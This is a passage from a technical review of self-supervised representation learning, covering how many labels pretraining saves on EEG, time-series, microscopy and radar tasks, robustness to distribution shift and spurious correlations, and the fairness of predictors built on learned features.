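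However, scrambling removed information needed to predict some of the labels. When the researchers trained and tested the small supervised network on scrambled recordings, its score fell from 0.341 to zero on event-related potentials, and from 0.440 to 0.168 and 0.395 to 0.075 on two motor-imagery datasets. Its score changed by less than 0.03 on sleep stages, abnormal recordings and flickering lights. Pretraining therefore helped most on tasks that spectra are enough to solve. On average, encoders pretrained on real EEG gained nothing measurable from the rest of the signal, though this does not prove that they use only spectra.

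A mismatch between the pretraining recordings and the later tasks might have been to blame, so the researchers also pretrained encoders on each task's own recordings. Reconstruction alone gave scores of 0.074 on motor imagery and 0.005 on event-related potentials. They then trained the same encoder with a small additional term for the labels:

loss = reconstruction error + 0.02 × classification error

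The scores on new people rose to 0.367 and 0.277, while the reconstruction error increased by less than 1%. The recordings therefore contained the information, and the encoder could represent it and still reconstruct them almost as well. When training continued without the label term, the scores fell to 0.146 and 0.013. Reconstruction alone did little to make the encoder learn or keep these features, much as Balestriero and LeCun found for image details that contribute little to pixel variation.

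Pretraining did not help more when there were fewer labels. Across the published encoders, the average gain was 0.063 with 32 labelled recordings per class, 0.069 with 128, and 0.070 with all the labels. The counts of 32 and 128 include recordings used for tuning. But compared with an untrained encoder, pretraining saved most of the labels needed to reach a similar score. On the six datasets used for the scrambling experiment, the encoder pretrained on real EEG scored 0.237 with 32 labels per class, and its untrained copy needed all the labels to reach 0.246.

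Hand-made features reduced the number of labels needed by about as much as pretrained features did. Adding pretrained features to them raised the average score by 0.004 with 32 labels per class and 0.001 with 128, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. On the motor imagery, flickering-light and sleep tasks, hand-made features alone scored higher than pretrained ones with either number of labels. The encoders were all frozen. Fine-tuning one of them with all the labels left the gap between pretrained and random weights about the same, but the study did not test fine-tuning with few labels.

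### Forecasting models as classifiers

Time series from other sensors give a similar result. Models trained to forecast on large collections of unlabelled series can also supply features for classification. In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Reverso and Chronos-Bolt, on six large datasets with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training labels. They froze the models and compared each with an untrained copy and with four established methods that need no pretraining. One of these methods, MiniRocket, slides thousands of short fixed patterns along a series, records how often each matches, and passes the results to a linear classifier.

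The results below, in percentage points of accuracy, are for a dataset of phone movements where the task is to recognise what the owner is doing.

| Share of labels | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of Chronos-Bolt over its untrained copy | +22.9 | +8.5 | +7.0 |
| Best pretrained features minus best method without pretraining | −16.9 | −5.1 | −1.9 |

Pretraining helped most when labels were scarcest, as is usually argued, but the pretrained features were also furthest behind the simple methods then. Across all datasets and label budgets, the best pretrained features did worse than the simple methods in 15 of 17 cases and tied in the other two, even though Jain and colleagues picked the best of six versions for each comparison. However, on recordings of insect wingbeats the gap grew from 3.9 to 7.2 points as labels were added, and on seismograms it stayed at about one point.

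Some of the gap arises because both forecasting models rescale every series to a standard range. This is convenient for forecasting but removes the strength of a movement, which helps distinguish walking from sitting. Giving the classifier a few simple statistics about the original amplitude recovered 6 to 9 points on phone movements. Fine-tuning Reverso did not close the gap on any of the three datasets where the researchers tried it.

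They also nearly credited pretraining with a gain it had not produced. Adding features computed from Reverso's internal states improved an already strong version of MiniRocket by 2.6 points on insect sounds with 1% of the labels, but features from the untrained copy of Reverso improved it by 2.7 points.

### Unlabelled data of the right kind

In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) compared pretraining on microscope images of zebrafish embryos with pretraining on everyday photographs. The task was to sort embryo images into ten classes, most of them defects caused by a chemical disturbing one of the signalling pathways that guide development. The pretraining method, SwAV, trains an encoder to assign two altered versions of an image to the same learned cluster. The researchers then fine-tuned each network with 5%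 of the labels, which covered thousands of images but only about 168 embryos.

| Pretraining | Accuracy with 5% of the labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Embryo images, no labels | 70.2 |
| ImageNet and then embryo images, no labels | 66.8 |
| ImageNet, no labels | 58.8 |
| None | 45.7 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 27.1 |

Pretraining on embryos raised accuracy 24 points above that of a network trained from scratch, about twice the gain from pretraining on ImageNet without labels. With all the labels, the networks pretrained without labels and the one trained from scratch were nearly equal, at 88.0% to 88.9%.

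The score of 27.1% probably reflects the fine-tuning settings more than the features. Each figure is an average over five learning rates, but two of the five runs with that network failed and were left out. A linear probe trained with all the labels on the same network's frozen features reached 62.0%, compared with 53.9% for the network pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Averaging may also have lowered the score for training from scratch, since that network was more sensitive to the learning rate.

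Radar images differ even more from everyday photographs. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) studied synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from reflected radio waves. Its ten tasks involved recognising vehicles, often under conditions absent from the training images. The table shows average accuracy for a nearest-neighbour probe and for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Both used the full training sets.

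| Encoder | Nearest neighbour (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, web photographs | 29.5 | 71.7 |
| The same, then about 110,000 radar images | 61.6 | 73.5 |
| The same, with 68,000 more from one of the benchmarks | 79.6 | 84.0 |

The additional pretraining used no labels. DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on web photographs, reached only 34.4% with the nearest-neighbour probe, so a far larger encoder was a poor substitute for training on radar images. A version of DINOv3 trained on ordinary satellite photographs scored 25.6%, against 30.8% for a web version of the same size, even though satellite photographs seem closer to the task. Inkawhich suggests that an encoder learns about scenes from satellite photographs, whereas these tasks are about individual objects.

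The first two encoders in the table performed almost equally well after fine-tuning with plentiful labels, but they differed more when labels were few. On a task with 40 types of vehicle, the encoder that had seen radar images led the original by 7.3 points with 10 labels per class and 8.6 points with 25. From 100 labels per class onwards, the original was slightly ahead. The third encoder led by well over 20 points at up to 100 labels per class, but it had already seen the task's 68,000 training images without their labels, and few users will have that many images of the vehicles they want to recognise.

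A pretraining objective that seems well suited to a task still needs testing. In *Phenomenon-Graph JEPA*, Álvarez Casado, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pretrained an encoder on heartbeat and breathing signals recorded by radar and cameras. It learned to predict one heartbeat signal from another and one breathing signal from another. On a dataset of 50 people, pretraining raised the average height of the label curve by 3.9 points over the same network trained only with labels. But when the researchers crossed the pairs, so that the encoder had to predict breathing from heartbeat signals, they could not show that the original pairing was better. On a second dataset, of wrist signals from 15 people, they found no clear advantage for pretraining.

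The pretraining also used some label information. Álvarez Casado and colleagues used the annotated start and end of each activity to choose which stretches of signal to pair, so both stretches in a pair always belonged to the same class.

### When pretraining saves labels

In these fields, pretraining saved the most labels when the unlabelled data resembled the task data, the objective favoured features that the task needs, and good features or methods did not already exist. Meeting only some of these conditions was often not enough. The motor-imagery encoders learned from the task's own recordings, but the reconstruction objective did little to make them keep the relevant details. For sleep staging, the objective produced useful features, but a spectrum provides much the same information and takes almost no effort to compute.

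The evidence that existing features matter is strongest for EEG and other time series, because researchers in those fields tested simple alternatives carefully. FOMO25 and the zebrafish and radar studies compared pretrained networks only with other networks. Hand-made features may well be weaker for such images than spectra are for EEG, but until someone includes them in the comparison, we won't know how many labels pretraining saves over the best available alternative.

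Someone with a new task can first check the existing features by training a simple classifier on them with the available labels. Choosing between encoders this way is harder. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on 20 held-out cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points, which is larger than most differences between good encoders. With as few labels as in FOMO25, results on similar tasks with more labels are usually a better guide.

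## Tests of robustness to changed conditions

A label curve usually shows accuracy on data from the same source as the labels. In use, a predictor's inputs often differ from those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. In FOMO25, for example, the test scans came from a different country.

Many failures under distribution shift come from spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of the tench, a freshwater fish. Most ImageNet photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish, so a classifier can do well by recognising anglers and then miss a tench in a pond.

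Supervised training may teach a network only the easiest feature that predicts the label. With the usual log loss, the gradient that raises the correct class's score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that class. Suppose photos of a fish usually include the angler who caught it. If the angler alone raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the signal for learning what the fish looks like is 50 times weaker.

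Training without labels has no such stopping point. An autoencoder has to reconstruct both the angler and the fish, and a contrastive encoder can use both to tell one photograph from another. The learned representation is therefore more likely to include both, but it may not, because contrastive training can also suppress features.

### Does the fault lie in the features or in the predictor?

In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared supervised learning with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four kinds of autoencoder. They used two synthetic datasets, two real ones, and versions of the real ones with an adjustable spurious correlation. They trained each encoder under the original conditions, froze it, and then trained two linear probes on it, one with labels from the original conditions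 and the other with labels from the changed conditions.

Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary head on original data, *B* its accuracy on shifted data, and *C* the accuracy of the retrained head on shifted data. The drop in accuracy then has two parts:

*A* − *B* = (*C* − *B*) + (*A* − *C*)

Shi and colleagues call *C* − *B* the head bias, which is the part that retraining the head recovers. They call *A* − *C* the shift sensitivity, which is the part that remains.

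Each MNIST-CIFAR image shows a handwritten digit next to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the original data, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane. In the shifted data, the pairing is random, and the task is to name the vehicle. The table gives averages for each family of methods, with the first two columns calculated from the published figures.

| Training of the encoder | Original data, ordinary head (%) | Shifted data, ordinary head (%) | Shifted data, retrained head (%) | Head bias | Shift sensitivity |
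|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 99.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoders | 99.9 | 50.6 | 79.9 | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 47.6 |

With the ordinary head, all three do little better than guessing, because the head relies on the digit. Someone who tested only that head would conclude that pretraining without labels brings no robustness. Retraining the head shows that the self-supervised features had kept the vehicle all along, while the supervised features had mostly lost it. The robustness is therefore only potential until somebody supplies labels from the new conditions. (The remaining 13.7 points need not mean that the shift damaged the features. The original task could be solved from the digit, which is easier to read than the photograph.)

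The advantage of self-supervised features over supervised ones depends on a perfect correlation between shape and colour. On coloured dSprites images in which each shape always had its own colour, a retrained head identified the shape 82.7% of the time from self-supervised features, 52.5% from autoencoder features and 44.0% from supervised features. Guessing would give 33.3%. When the correlation was 0.75 or lower, the supervised network also learned shape, and its features and the self-supervised features both gave perfect accuracy, while the autoencoder features stayed near 50%.

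Perfect correlations are rare in large datasets but common in small ones. If a shortcut holds in 95% of cases, the chance that it holds in all of 20 random labelled cases is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A network trained from scratch on such a sample has no counterexamples to learn from. A pretrained encoder may still supply the right feature, but those 20 labels don't provide enough information for a probe to select it over the shortcut.

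Results on real data are less clear. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue images from several hospitals. In FMoW, the task is to identify the type of building or land use in satellite images, and accuracy is measured in the region where it is lowest.

| Training of the encoder | Tissue: original (%) | Tissue: shifted (%) | Tissue: head retrained (%) | Satellite: original (%) | Satellite: shifted (%) | Satellite: head retrained (%) |
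|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 91.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 | 38.7 | 22.3 | 29.6 |
| Autoencoders | 86.7 | 55.2 | 86.9 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 22.8 |
| Supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

On satellite images, the supervised network had by far the largest shift sensitivity, 37.7 points against 9.1 for self-supervised learning, but it was still the most accurate after the shift. Low sensitivity is of little value if the encoder was already poor before the shift, since even useless features would have a sensitivity of zero.

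On tissue images, the self-supervised encoders led by 3 points, which is not much larger than the variation between training runs. The gap grew when Shi and colleagues selected the training images so that the hospital an image came from perfectly predicted its label. With a retrained head, the self-supervised encoders reached 80.9%, the autoencoders 83.1% and the supervised network 73.4%. This agrees with the synthetic results.

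Retraining the head helped every method on both real datasets, but it used labels from 10% of the shifted test set, which is thousands of labels for the tissue images. The main comparisons use only this percentage, so they don't show how much retraining would help with 20 or 100 labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised networks often keep the right feature too. Each picture in their Waterbirds dataset combines a photograph of a bird with a background of land or water. The background matched the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. After ordinary training, a network was right 98.1% of the time on average but only 74.9% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land.

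They then replaced the network's last layer with a new one trained on held-out examples in which all groups were equally common, keeping the rest of the network frozen. They used the lasso penalty so that the new layer could drop irrelevant features.

| Task | Worst group, before (%) | Worst group, after (%) | Average, before (%) | Average, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land or water bird | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
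| CelebA: blond hair or not | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These results matched those of methods that retrain the whole network, which takes far more compute. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps in most cases.

All these networks started from pretrained weights, so they may have already learned many features of birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. When the correlation between digit and vehicle was 99%, a new last layer recovered the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits. When the correlation was perfect, it did not, although it still recovered simpler features, such as a second digit or an item of clothing.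 In both studies, supervised training lost the useful feature when the shortcut was perfectly predictive and much easier to learn.

Collecting balanced labels can take a lot of labelling. Blond men make up 1% of CelebA, so finding 100 of them means labelling about 10,000 photographs chosen at random. Later work suggests that this labelling is unavoidable. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), last-layer retraining works mainly because the held-out examples are better balanced, and it helps much less when they are as unbalanced as the training set. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the predictor susceptible to spurious correlations.

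A new last layer also cannot change what the features emphasise. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images whose textures had been scrambled, which raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images raises the share to 81.4%.

### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

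Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that when the features are good but the head is wrong, adjusting the entire encoder can worsen performance on shifted data. They tested encoders pretrained with contrastive learning or on captioned images, using six original datasets and ten shifted ones. One shift went from sketches of objects to photographs and paintings, and another from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe.

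| Method | Original conditions (%) | Shifted conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Suppose the true label is *y* = 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and a pretrained encoder computes *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is ideal. Even if *x*₂ is 0 in every labelled example, a linear probe learns to predict 2*z*, which is correct for all values of *x*₁ and *x*₂.

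Fine-tuning starts with a head weight *v* of 0 and adjusts it together with the encoder's weight on *x*₁, called *b*, which starts at 1. The encoder's weight on *x*₂ stays at 1 because its gradient is zero when *x*₂ = 0, as in all the training examples. If the training steps are small, *b*² − *v*² stays at 1, and training stops when *vb* = 2, which gives *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b* ≈ 1.60. The model then fits the training data perfectly, but when *x*₂ varies, it contributes 1.25*x*₂ to the prediction instead of 2*x*₂.

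Starting from the trained probe avoids the problem. With *v* = 2 the error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With real encoders the probe is only approximately right, but fine-tuning still has less to change. On one dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that features moved about 20 times less when fine-tuning started from a probe. Stopping fine-tuning early was not a good substitute. Even when they chose the stopping point using the shifted test data, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probes.

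A probe does better than fine-tuning on shifted data only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Fine-tuning did better on the two shifted datasets that closely imitated the original ones, and it could also do better with a weaker encoder. The training sets had at least 20,000 labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't directly test how the methods compare with few labels. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes could do better even without a shift when there were very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

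### Combinations that never occurred in training

A shift can also consist of familiar factors in new combinations. One might expect an encoder that has seen red cubes and blue balls to handle a blue cube, especially if it represents colour and shape in separate coordinates. This is easy to test with images whose factors are known.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained three kinds of VAE on two synthetic datasets with some combinations of factors left out, such as squares in the right half of the image. They then tested whether each VAE could reconstruct the missing images. The VAEs succeeded only in easy cases, where few combinations were missing, and more disentangled ones did no better. The results were the same when the decoder was given the true factors directly. This suggests that much of the failure lay in generating the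 images, which a probe never has to do, so the test provides less evidence about predictors than about decoders.

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2021) tested how well predictors could recover factors such as a coloured cube's position from images of the cube and a robotic finger. When the encoder had seen every colour but the predictor had labels for only some, disentangled features clearly helped with the other colours. This makes sense because a predictor of position can ignore colour if colour has its own coordinate. When the encoder had never seen the test colours, disentanglement made little difference, and adding noise to the training images helped more.

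Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test, in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, leaving some combinations or ranges of factors out of the training data. For example, a model trained on small and medium objects might have to estimate the size of large ones. All the methods struggled, whether or not they used labels. However, when only one factor was outside its training range, the models still estimated the other factors fairly well.

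Disentanglement can therefore compensate for conditions missing from the labelled images, but the encoder still needs to have been trained on unlabelled images of those conditions. These experiments give little reason to expect disentanglement to help if the unlabelled images lack them too.

### Encoders that reveal the hospital

Pathology, the study of diseased tissue, offers a large real-world test. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so each laboratory's images have distinctive features unrelated to the patient. Most recent pathology encoders learn from unlabelled images by self-distillation and related methods, and their representations capture these features.

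De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at each image's 50 nearest neighbours in the feature space and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

If 30 of the 50 share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, the index is 0.75. Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. A linear classifier using the features of another encoder, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

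The hospital signature also caused errors. De Jong and colleagues examined the cases in which a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, and identified the images that led to each error. If the hospital had no effect, 20% of these images would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified case. Among the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2's feature space, over 95% did.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the test to 20 encoders and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every encoder. The research institute BIFOLD, where some of the team work, describes a predictor that classified clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because it associated the hospital the sample came from with healthy tissue. Correcting the features afterwards made such errors much rarer but did not eliminate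 them.

A readable hospital signature is not always harmful, though. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) describes a simple correction for images of stomach tissue, which subtracts each hospital's average feature vector and needs no labels. The correction reduced a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital from 91.0% to 70.9%, where always choosing the most common hospital would give 52%. A stronger correction reduced this to below 60% but did not improve performance on the diagnostic task any further. A predictor is misled when hospital and diagnosis are linked in its labelled data, so a probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital is a warning sign but does not measure the damage.

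Developers can also adjust the encoder itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders to reduce the effect of scanners and stains. The encoders' average score on a revised robustness index, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for one collection of lymph-node images clustered partly by hospital and not at all by the presence of cancer. Afterwards they clustered largely by the presence of cancer and not by hospital, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning.

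Scores on ordinary tasks rose much less. For instance, the average over 63 whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Still, this shows that fine-tuning need not distort good features. Kumar and colleagues fitted encoders to the labels of one task under one set of conditions, whereas Filiot and colleagues trained them to ignore a change in conditions. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, also report consistent gains from such an approach, which can use unlabelled images from the new hospital but does not need them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar improvements from a small update trained on public images.

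A predictor's accuracy under normal conditions poorly predicts its robustness to changed ones. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested 306 tumour classifiers under four simulated changes in staining. The correlation between a classifier's accuracy under normal conditions and its robustness measure was only −0.28, so accuracy explained about 8% of the variation in that measure.

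### Shortcuts in other current encoders

Chest X-rays contain another spurious correlation. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis. A model that relies on the drain will do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six encoders trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher at detecting collapsed lungs when a drain was visible, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

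These encoders classified images by comparing them with short descriptions of each disease, so the shortcut could not have come from a separately trained head. It probably came from pretraining, since images with drains tend to accompany reports of collapsed lungs. Patients with and without drains may also differ in other ways, so the drain might not explain the whole gap.

Even DINOv3's features can become much less useful when conditions change. In *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection*, Al-Zyoud and El Saddik (2026) trained linear probes on a small, frozen version of the model to detect forged videos of faces. With the default features, AUROC was 0.784 on kinds of forgery seen in training and averaged 0.684 on kinds left out. On two other video collections, it was 0.660 and 0.713.

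The method used to rescale the features before the probe also mattered. Whitening uses the training data to give every direction of the features the same variance. It scored 0.777 on familiar forgeries, almost as well as the default, but fell to 0.540 on one of the other collections, close to guessing. With a larger version of the encoder, whitening was the better choice on that collection. A user therefore needs at least some labelled examples from outside the training conditions to choose between such options.

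### Broad data or no labels?

Many robust encoders were trained without labels, but their robustness may come from their training data, which was usually far more varied. Shi and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects, because they trained all eight of their methods on the same images. Training without labels helped most clearly when a shortcut feature perfectly predicted the label in the training data, but the supervised network still did better on ordinary satellite images.

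Most of the pathology encoders learned without labels, yet their robustness varied widely. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 encoders tested by Kömen and colleagues had robustness indices from 0.463 to 0.877, and that robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). According to BIFOLD, larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models that had learned from both images and written reports. The reports are a form of human supervision, so the success of the models that used them is further evidence that robustness does not depend on avoiding supervision.

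These comparisons are between already trained encoders, and those trained on more data also tend to be larger and newer. When Siméoni and colleagues trained the same encoder on different image collections, the broadest mixture gave only slightly better results on ObjectNet than unselected web images. Broad training data seems to help most when it covers the particular change a predictor will be exposed to. The theory of Kumar and colleagues similarly assumes that the pretrained features already suit both the original and the shifted inputs, which is plausible if pretraining covered both.

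Unlabelled data still has the advantage of being much cheaper to collect from many places. A hospital network could pretrain on slides from all its laboratories even if only one of them had pathologists with time to label. The encoder's training data would cover every scanner and stain, but a probe trained on that one laboratory's labels could still learn shortcuts specific to that laboratory. A few labels from each of the other laboratories would help to reveal these shortcuts, and may be more useful than the same number from the first.

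## Fairness of predictors built on general-purpose representations

An encoder that keeps most of the variation in its data will usually keep information about people's sex, age or race, along with the factors a later task needs. A predictor can then use a patient's age as a shortcut, just as it can use the hospital a tissue image came from. Researchers call a property such as age a sensitive attribute if predictions should not differ unfairly with it.

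Studies of representations mostly use two of the many definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires each prediction to be equally frequent in every group, so a bank that approves 40% of men must also approve 40% of women. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. Men and women who would repay a loan must have the same chance of approval, and so must men and women who would not repay. The parity gap and the equalized-odds gap measure how far a predictor falls short of each requirement, with 0 as the ideal.

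### Unfair predictions from independent factors

Predictions can be unfair even when the label has nothing to do with the sensitive attribute. For example, let the label *y* and the sensitive attribute *s* be independent flips of a fair coin, and let the predictor see only an input *x* that is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The four cases below are equally likely.

| Label *y* | Attribute *s* | Input *x* | Most accurate prediction |
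|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The label is always 0 when *x* is 0, and it is 1 two-thirds of the time when *x* is 1, so the most accurate predictor copies *x* and is right 75% of the time. It predicts 1 for everyone with *s* = 1 but for only half of those with *s* = 0, a parity gap of 0.5. It also fails equalized odds, because all its errors fall on people with *y* = 0 and *s* = 1, who always get the wrong prediction.

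In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues prove that even a predictor that uses the exact probability of each label given the input can violate demographic parity if the input mixes *y* with *s*. Their proof uses a variant of the coin example in which the input is 1 only if both *y* and *s* are 1, and a predictor that draws its answer at random with the correct probabilities instead of always choosing the more likely label. In the original coin example, such a predictor would output 1 two-thirds of the time when *x* = 1, and its parity gap would be one-third.

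No change of representation can fix the coin example. Any representation is computed from *x*, so it contains at most that one bit. Suppose a predictor says 1 with probability *a* when *x* = 1 and with a smaller probability *b* when *x* = 0. Then it says 1 to a share *a* of the people with *s* = 1 and to a share (*a* + *b*)/2 of the others, so

parity gap = (*a* − *b*)/2  and  accuracy = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/4

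Each percentage point of accuracy above chance adds two points to the gap, and a predictor can be perfectly fair only if its output does not depend on its input. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that even disentanglement may not help in such cases.

Many real inputs contain enough information to distinguish the sensitive attribute from the factor being predicted. For these inputs, a predictor can ignore the sensitive attribute without losing accuracy if the representation encodes that attribute in its own coordinates. Locatello and colleagues therefore expected predictors to be fairer when the encoder was more disentangled.

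### Disentanglement and fairness on synthetic images

They tested this on 12,600 encoders from the large study of disentanglement, which covered seven sets of images with known factors. For each encoder they went through the pairs of factors, treating one as the label and the other as the sensitive attribute. They trained boosted decision trees on 10,000 labelled images to predict the label, then measured

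unfairness = average over *s* of TV( p(*ŷ*), p(*ŷ* | *s*) )

Here *ŷ* is the prediction, and TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the coin example, the most accurate predictor outputs 1 in 75% of all cases, in 100% of those with *s* = 1 and in 50% of those with *s* = 0. Both distances are 0.25, so its unfairness is 0.25.

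Each encoder's unfairness score was the average over all its prediction tasks. On five of the seven datasets, the highest scores were between 0.15 and 0.25, so the worst encoders were nearly as unfair on average as the coin example, while others on the same data were much fairer. Higher scores on five of the six disentanglement measures were associated with lower unfairness on every dataset, most strongly for DCI.

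More disentangled encoders also tended to give more accurate predictions, which could explain the result, because a predictor that makes no errors satisfies parity when the label is independent of the sensitive attribute. To adjust for accuracy, the researchers took each encoder's disentanglement and unfairness scores and subtracted the averages for the five other encoders closest to it in accuracy. The relationship weakened but mostly remained. The exceptions included DCI and MIG on SmallNORB (a set of photographs of toys) and the FactorVAE score on Shapes3D.

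The link between accuracy and fairness could help someone choose a fairer encoder without data on the sensitive attribute. When Locatello and colleagues chose the encoder with the most accurate predictions, it was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This method is unreliable if the label is more common in one group than in another, because a perfectly accurate predictor then violates parity.

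The result may also depend on using decision trees, which benefit from separate coordinates much as sparse predictors do. Undoing a linear mixing of the features would not make an ordinary least-squares probe fairer, because its predictions would stay the same. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of encoder affects fairness, but it used simple images, independent factors and far more labels than many users have.

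### Representations meant to be fair for every task

Those encoders learned without information about which factors were sensitive. A data owner who knows which attribute is sensitive might try to remove it and publish the cleaned representation, so that every predictor built on it would be fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fair predictors for all tasks.

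One obstacle is that demographic parity depends on the population. Suppose a representation gives each loan applicant a high or low score, and half of each group in the country has a high score. Any rule based only on the score then satisfies parity nationally. But if 80% of one group's applicants at one branch have high scores and only 40% of the other group's do, approving only the high scorers gives a parity gap of 0.4 there.

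If a predictor does not treat everyone alike, it must accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. The proof considers a population made up only of those people, with equal numbers from each group, where the parity gap is 1. A representation is therefore safe for every population only if it gives everyone the same features, which makes it useless.

Even if the population never changes, a representation that allows accurate predictions on several tasks may not guarantee equalized odds. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group D would repay a loan, and half of each group will move house within a year, whether or not they would repay. If the representation allows perfect predictions of both, someone could use the repayment predictor to predict who will move. It would correctly identify 60% of the movers in group A and 30% of those in group D, so the true-positive rates would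 differ by 30 points. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for any two different tasks on the same population, no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on each and guarantee equalized odds for every predictor built on it, unless the groups have equal rates of positive labels on both tasks.

Guaranteeing fairness for every predictor is a very strong requirement, because the guarantee must hold even for users who want to discriminate. The repayment predictor makes no errors, so someone who used it to predict repayment would satisfy equalized odds. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for a data owner who doesn't trust the users, but less of one for a well-meaning user with an accurate predictor.

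Even well-meaning users can't judge a feature's effect on fairness in isolation. Lechner and colleagues show that adding a feature to one set can make the most accurate predictor less fair, while adding the same feature to another set makes it fairer. Two features that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, if a person belongs to group A exactly when two random bits differ, neither bit alone helps predict the group, but the two together determine it.

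Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, ask what a data owner can still guarantee if the population stays the same. They describe a representation by two numbers. The first, α, is the total variation distance between the features of the two groups, so it is small when the features say little about group membership. The second, β, is 1 minus the distance between the features of positive and negative examples, so it is small when the features predict the label well. They prove that seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps for parity and equalized odds, are all at most

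*C* · max(α, β)

where *C* depends on the sizes of the groups and on how common the positive label is in each. To see why, suppose both numbers are 0. The features then determine the label, and they have the same distribution in both groups. They must therefore also have the same distribution among the positives of both groups, and among the negatives. No predictor can treat the groups differently, whatever its user intends.

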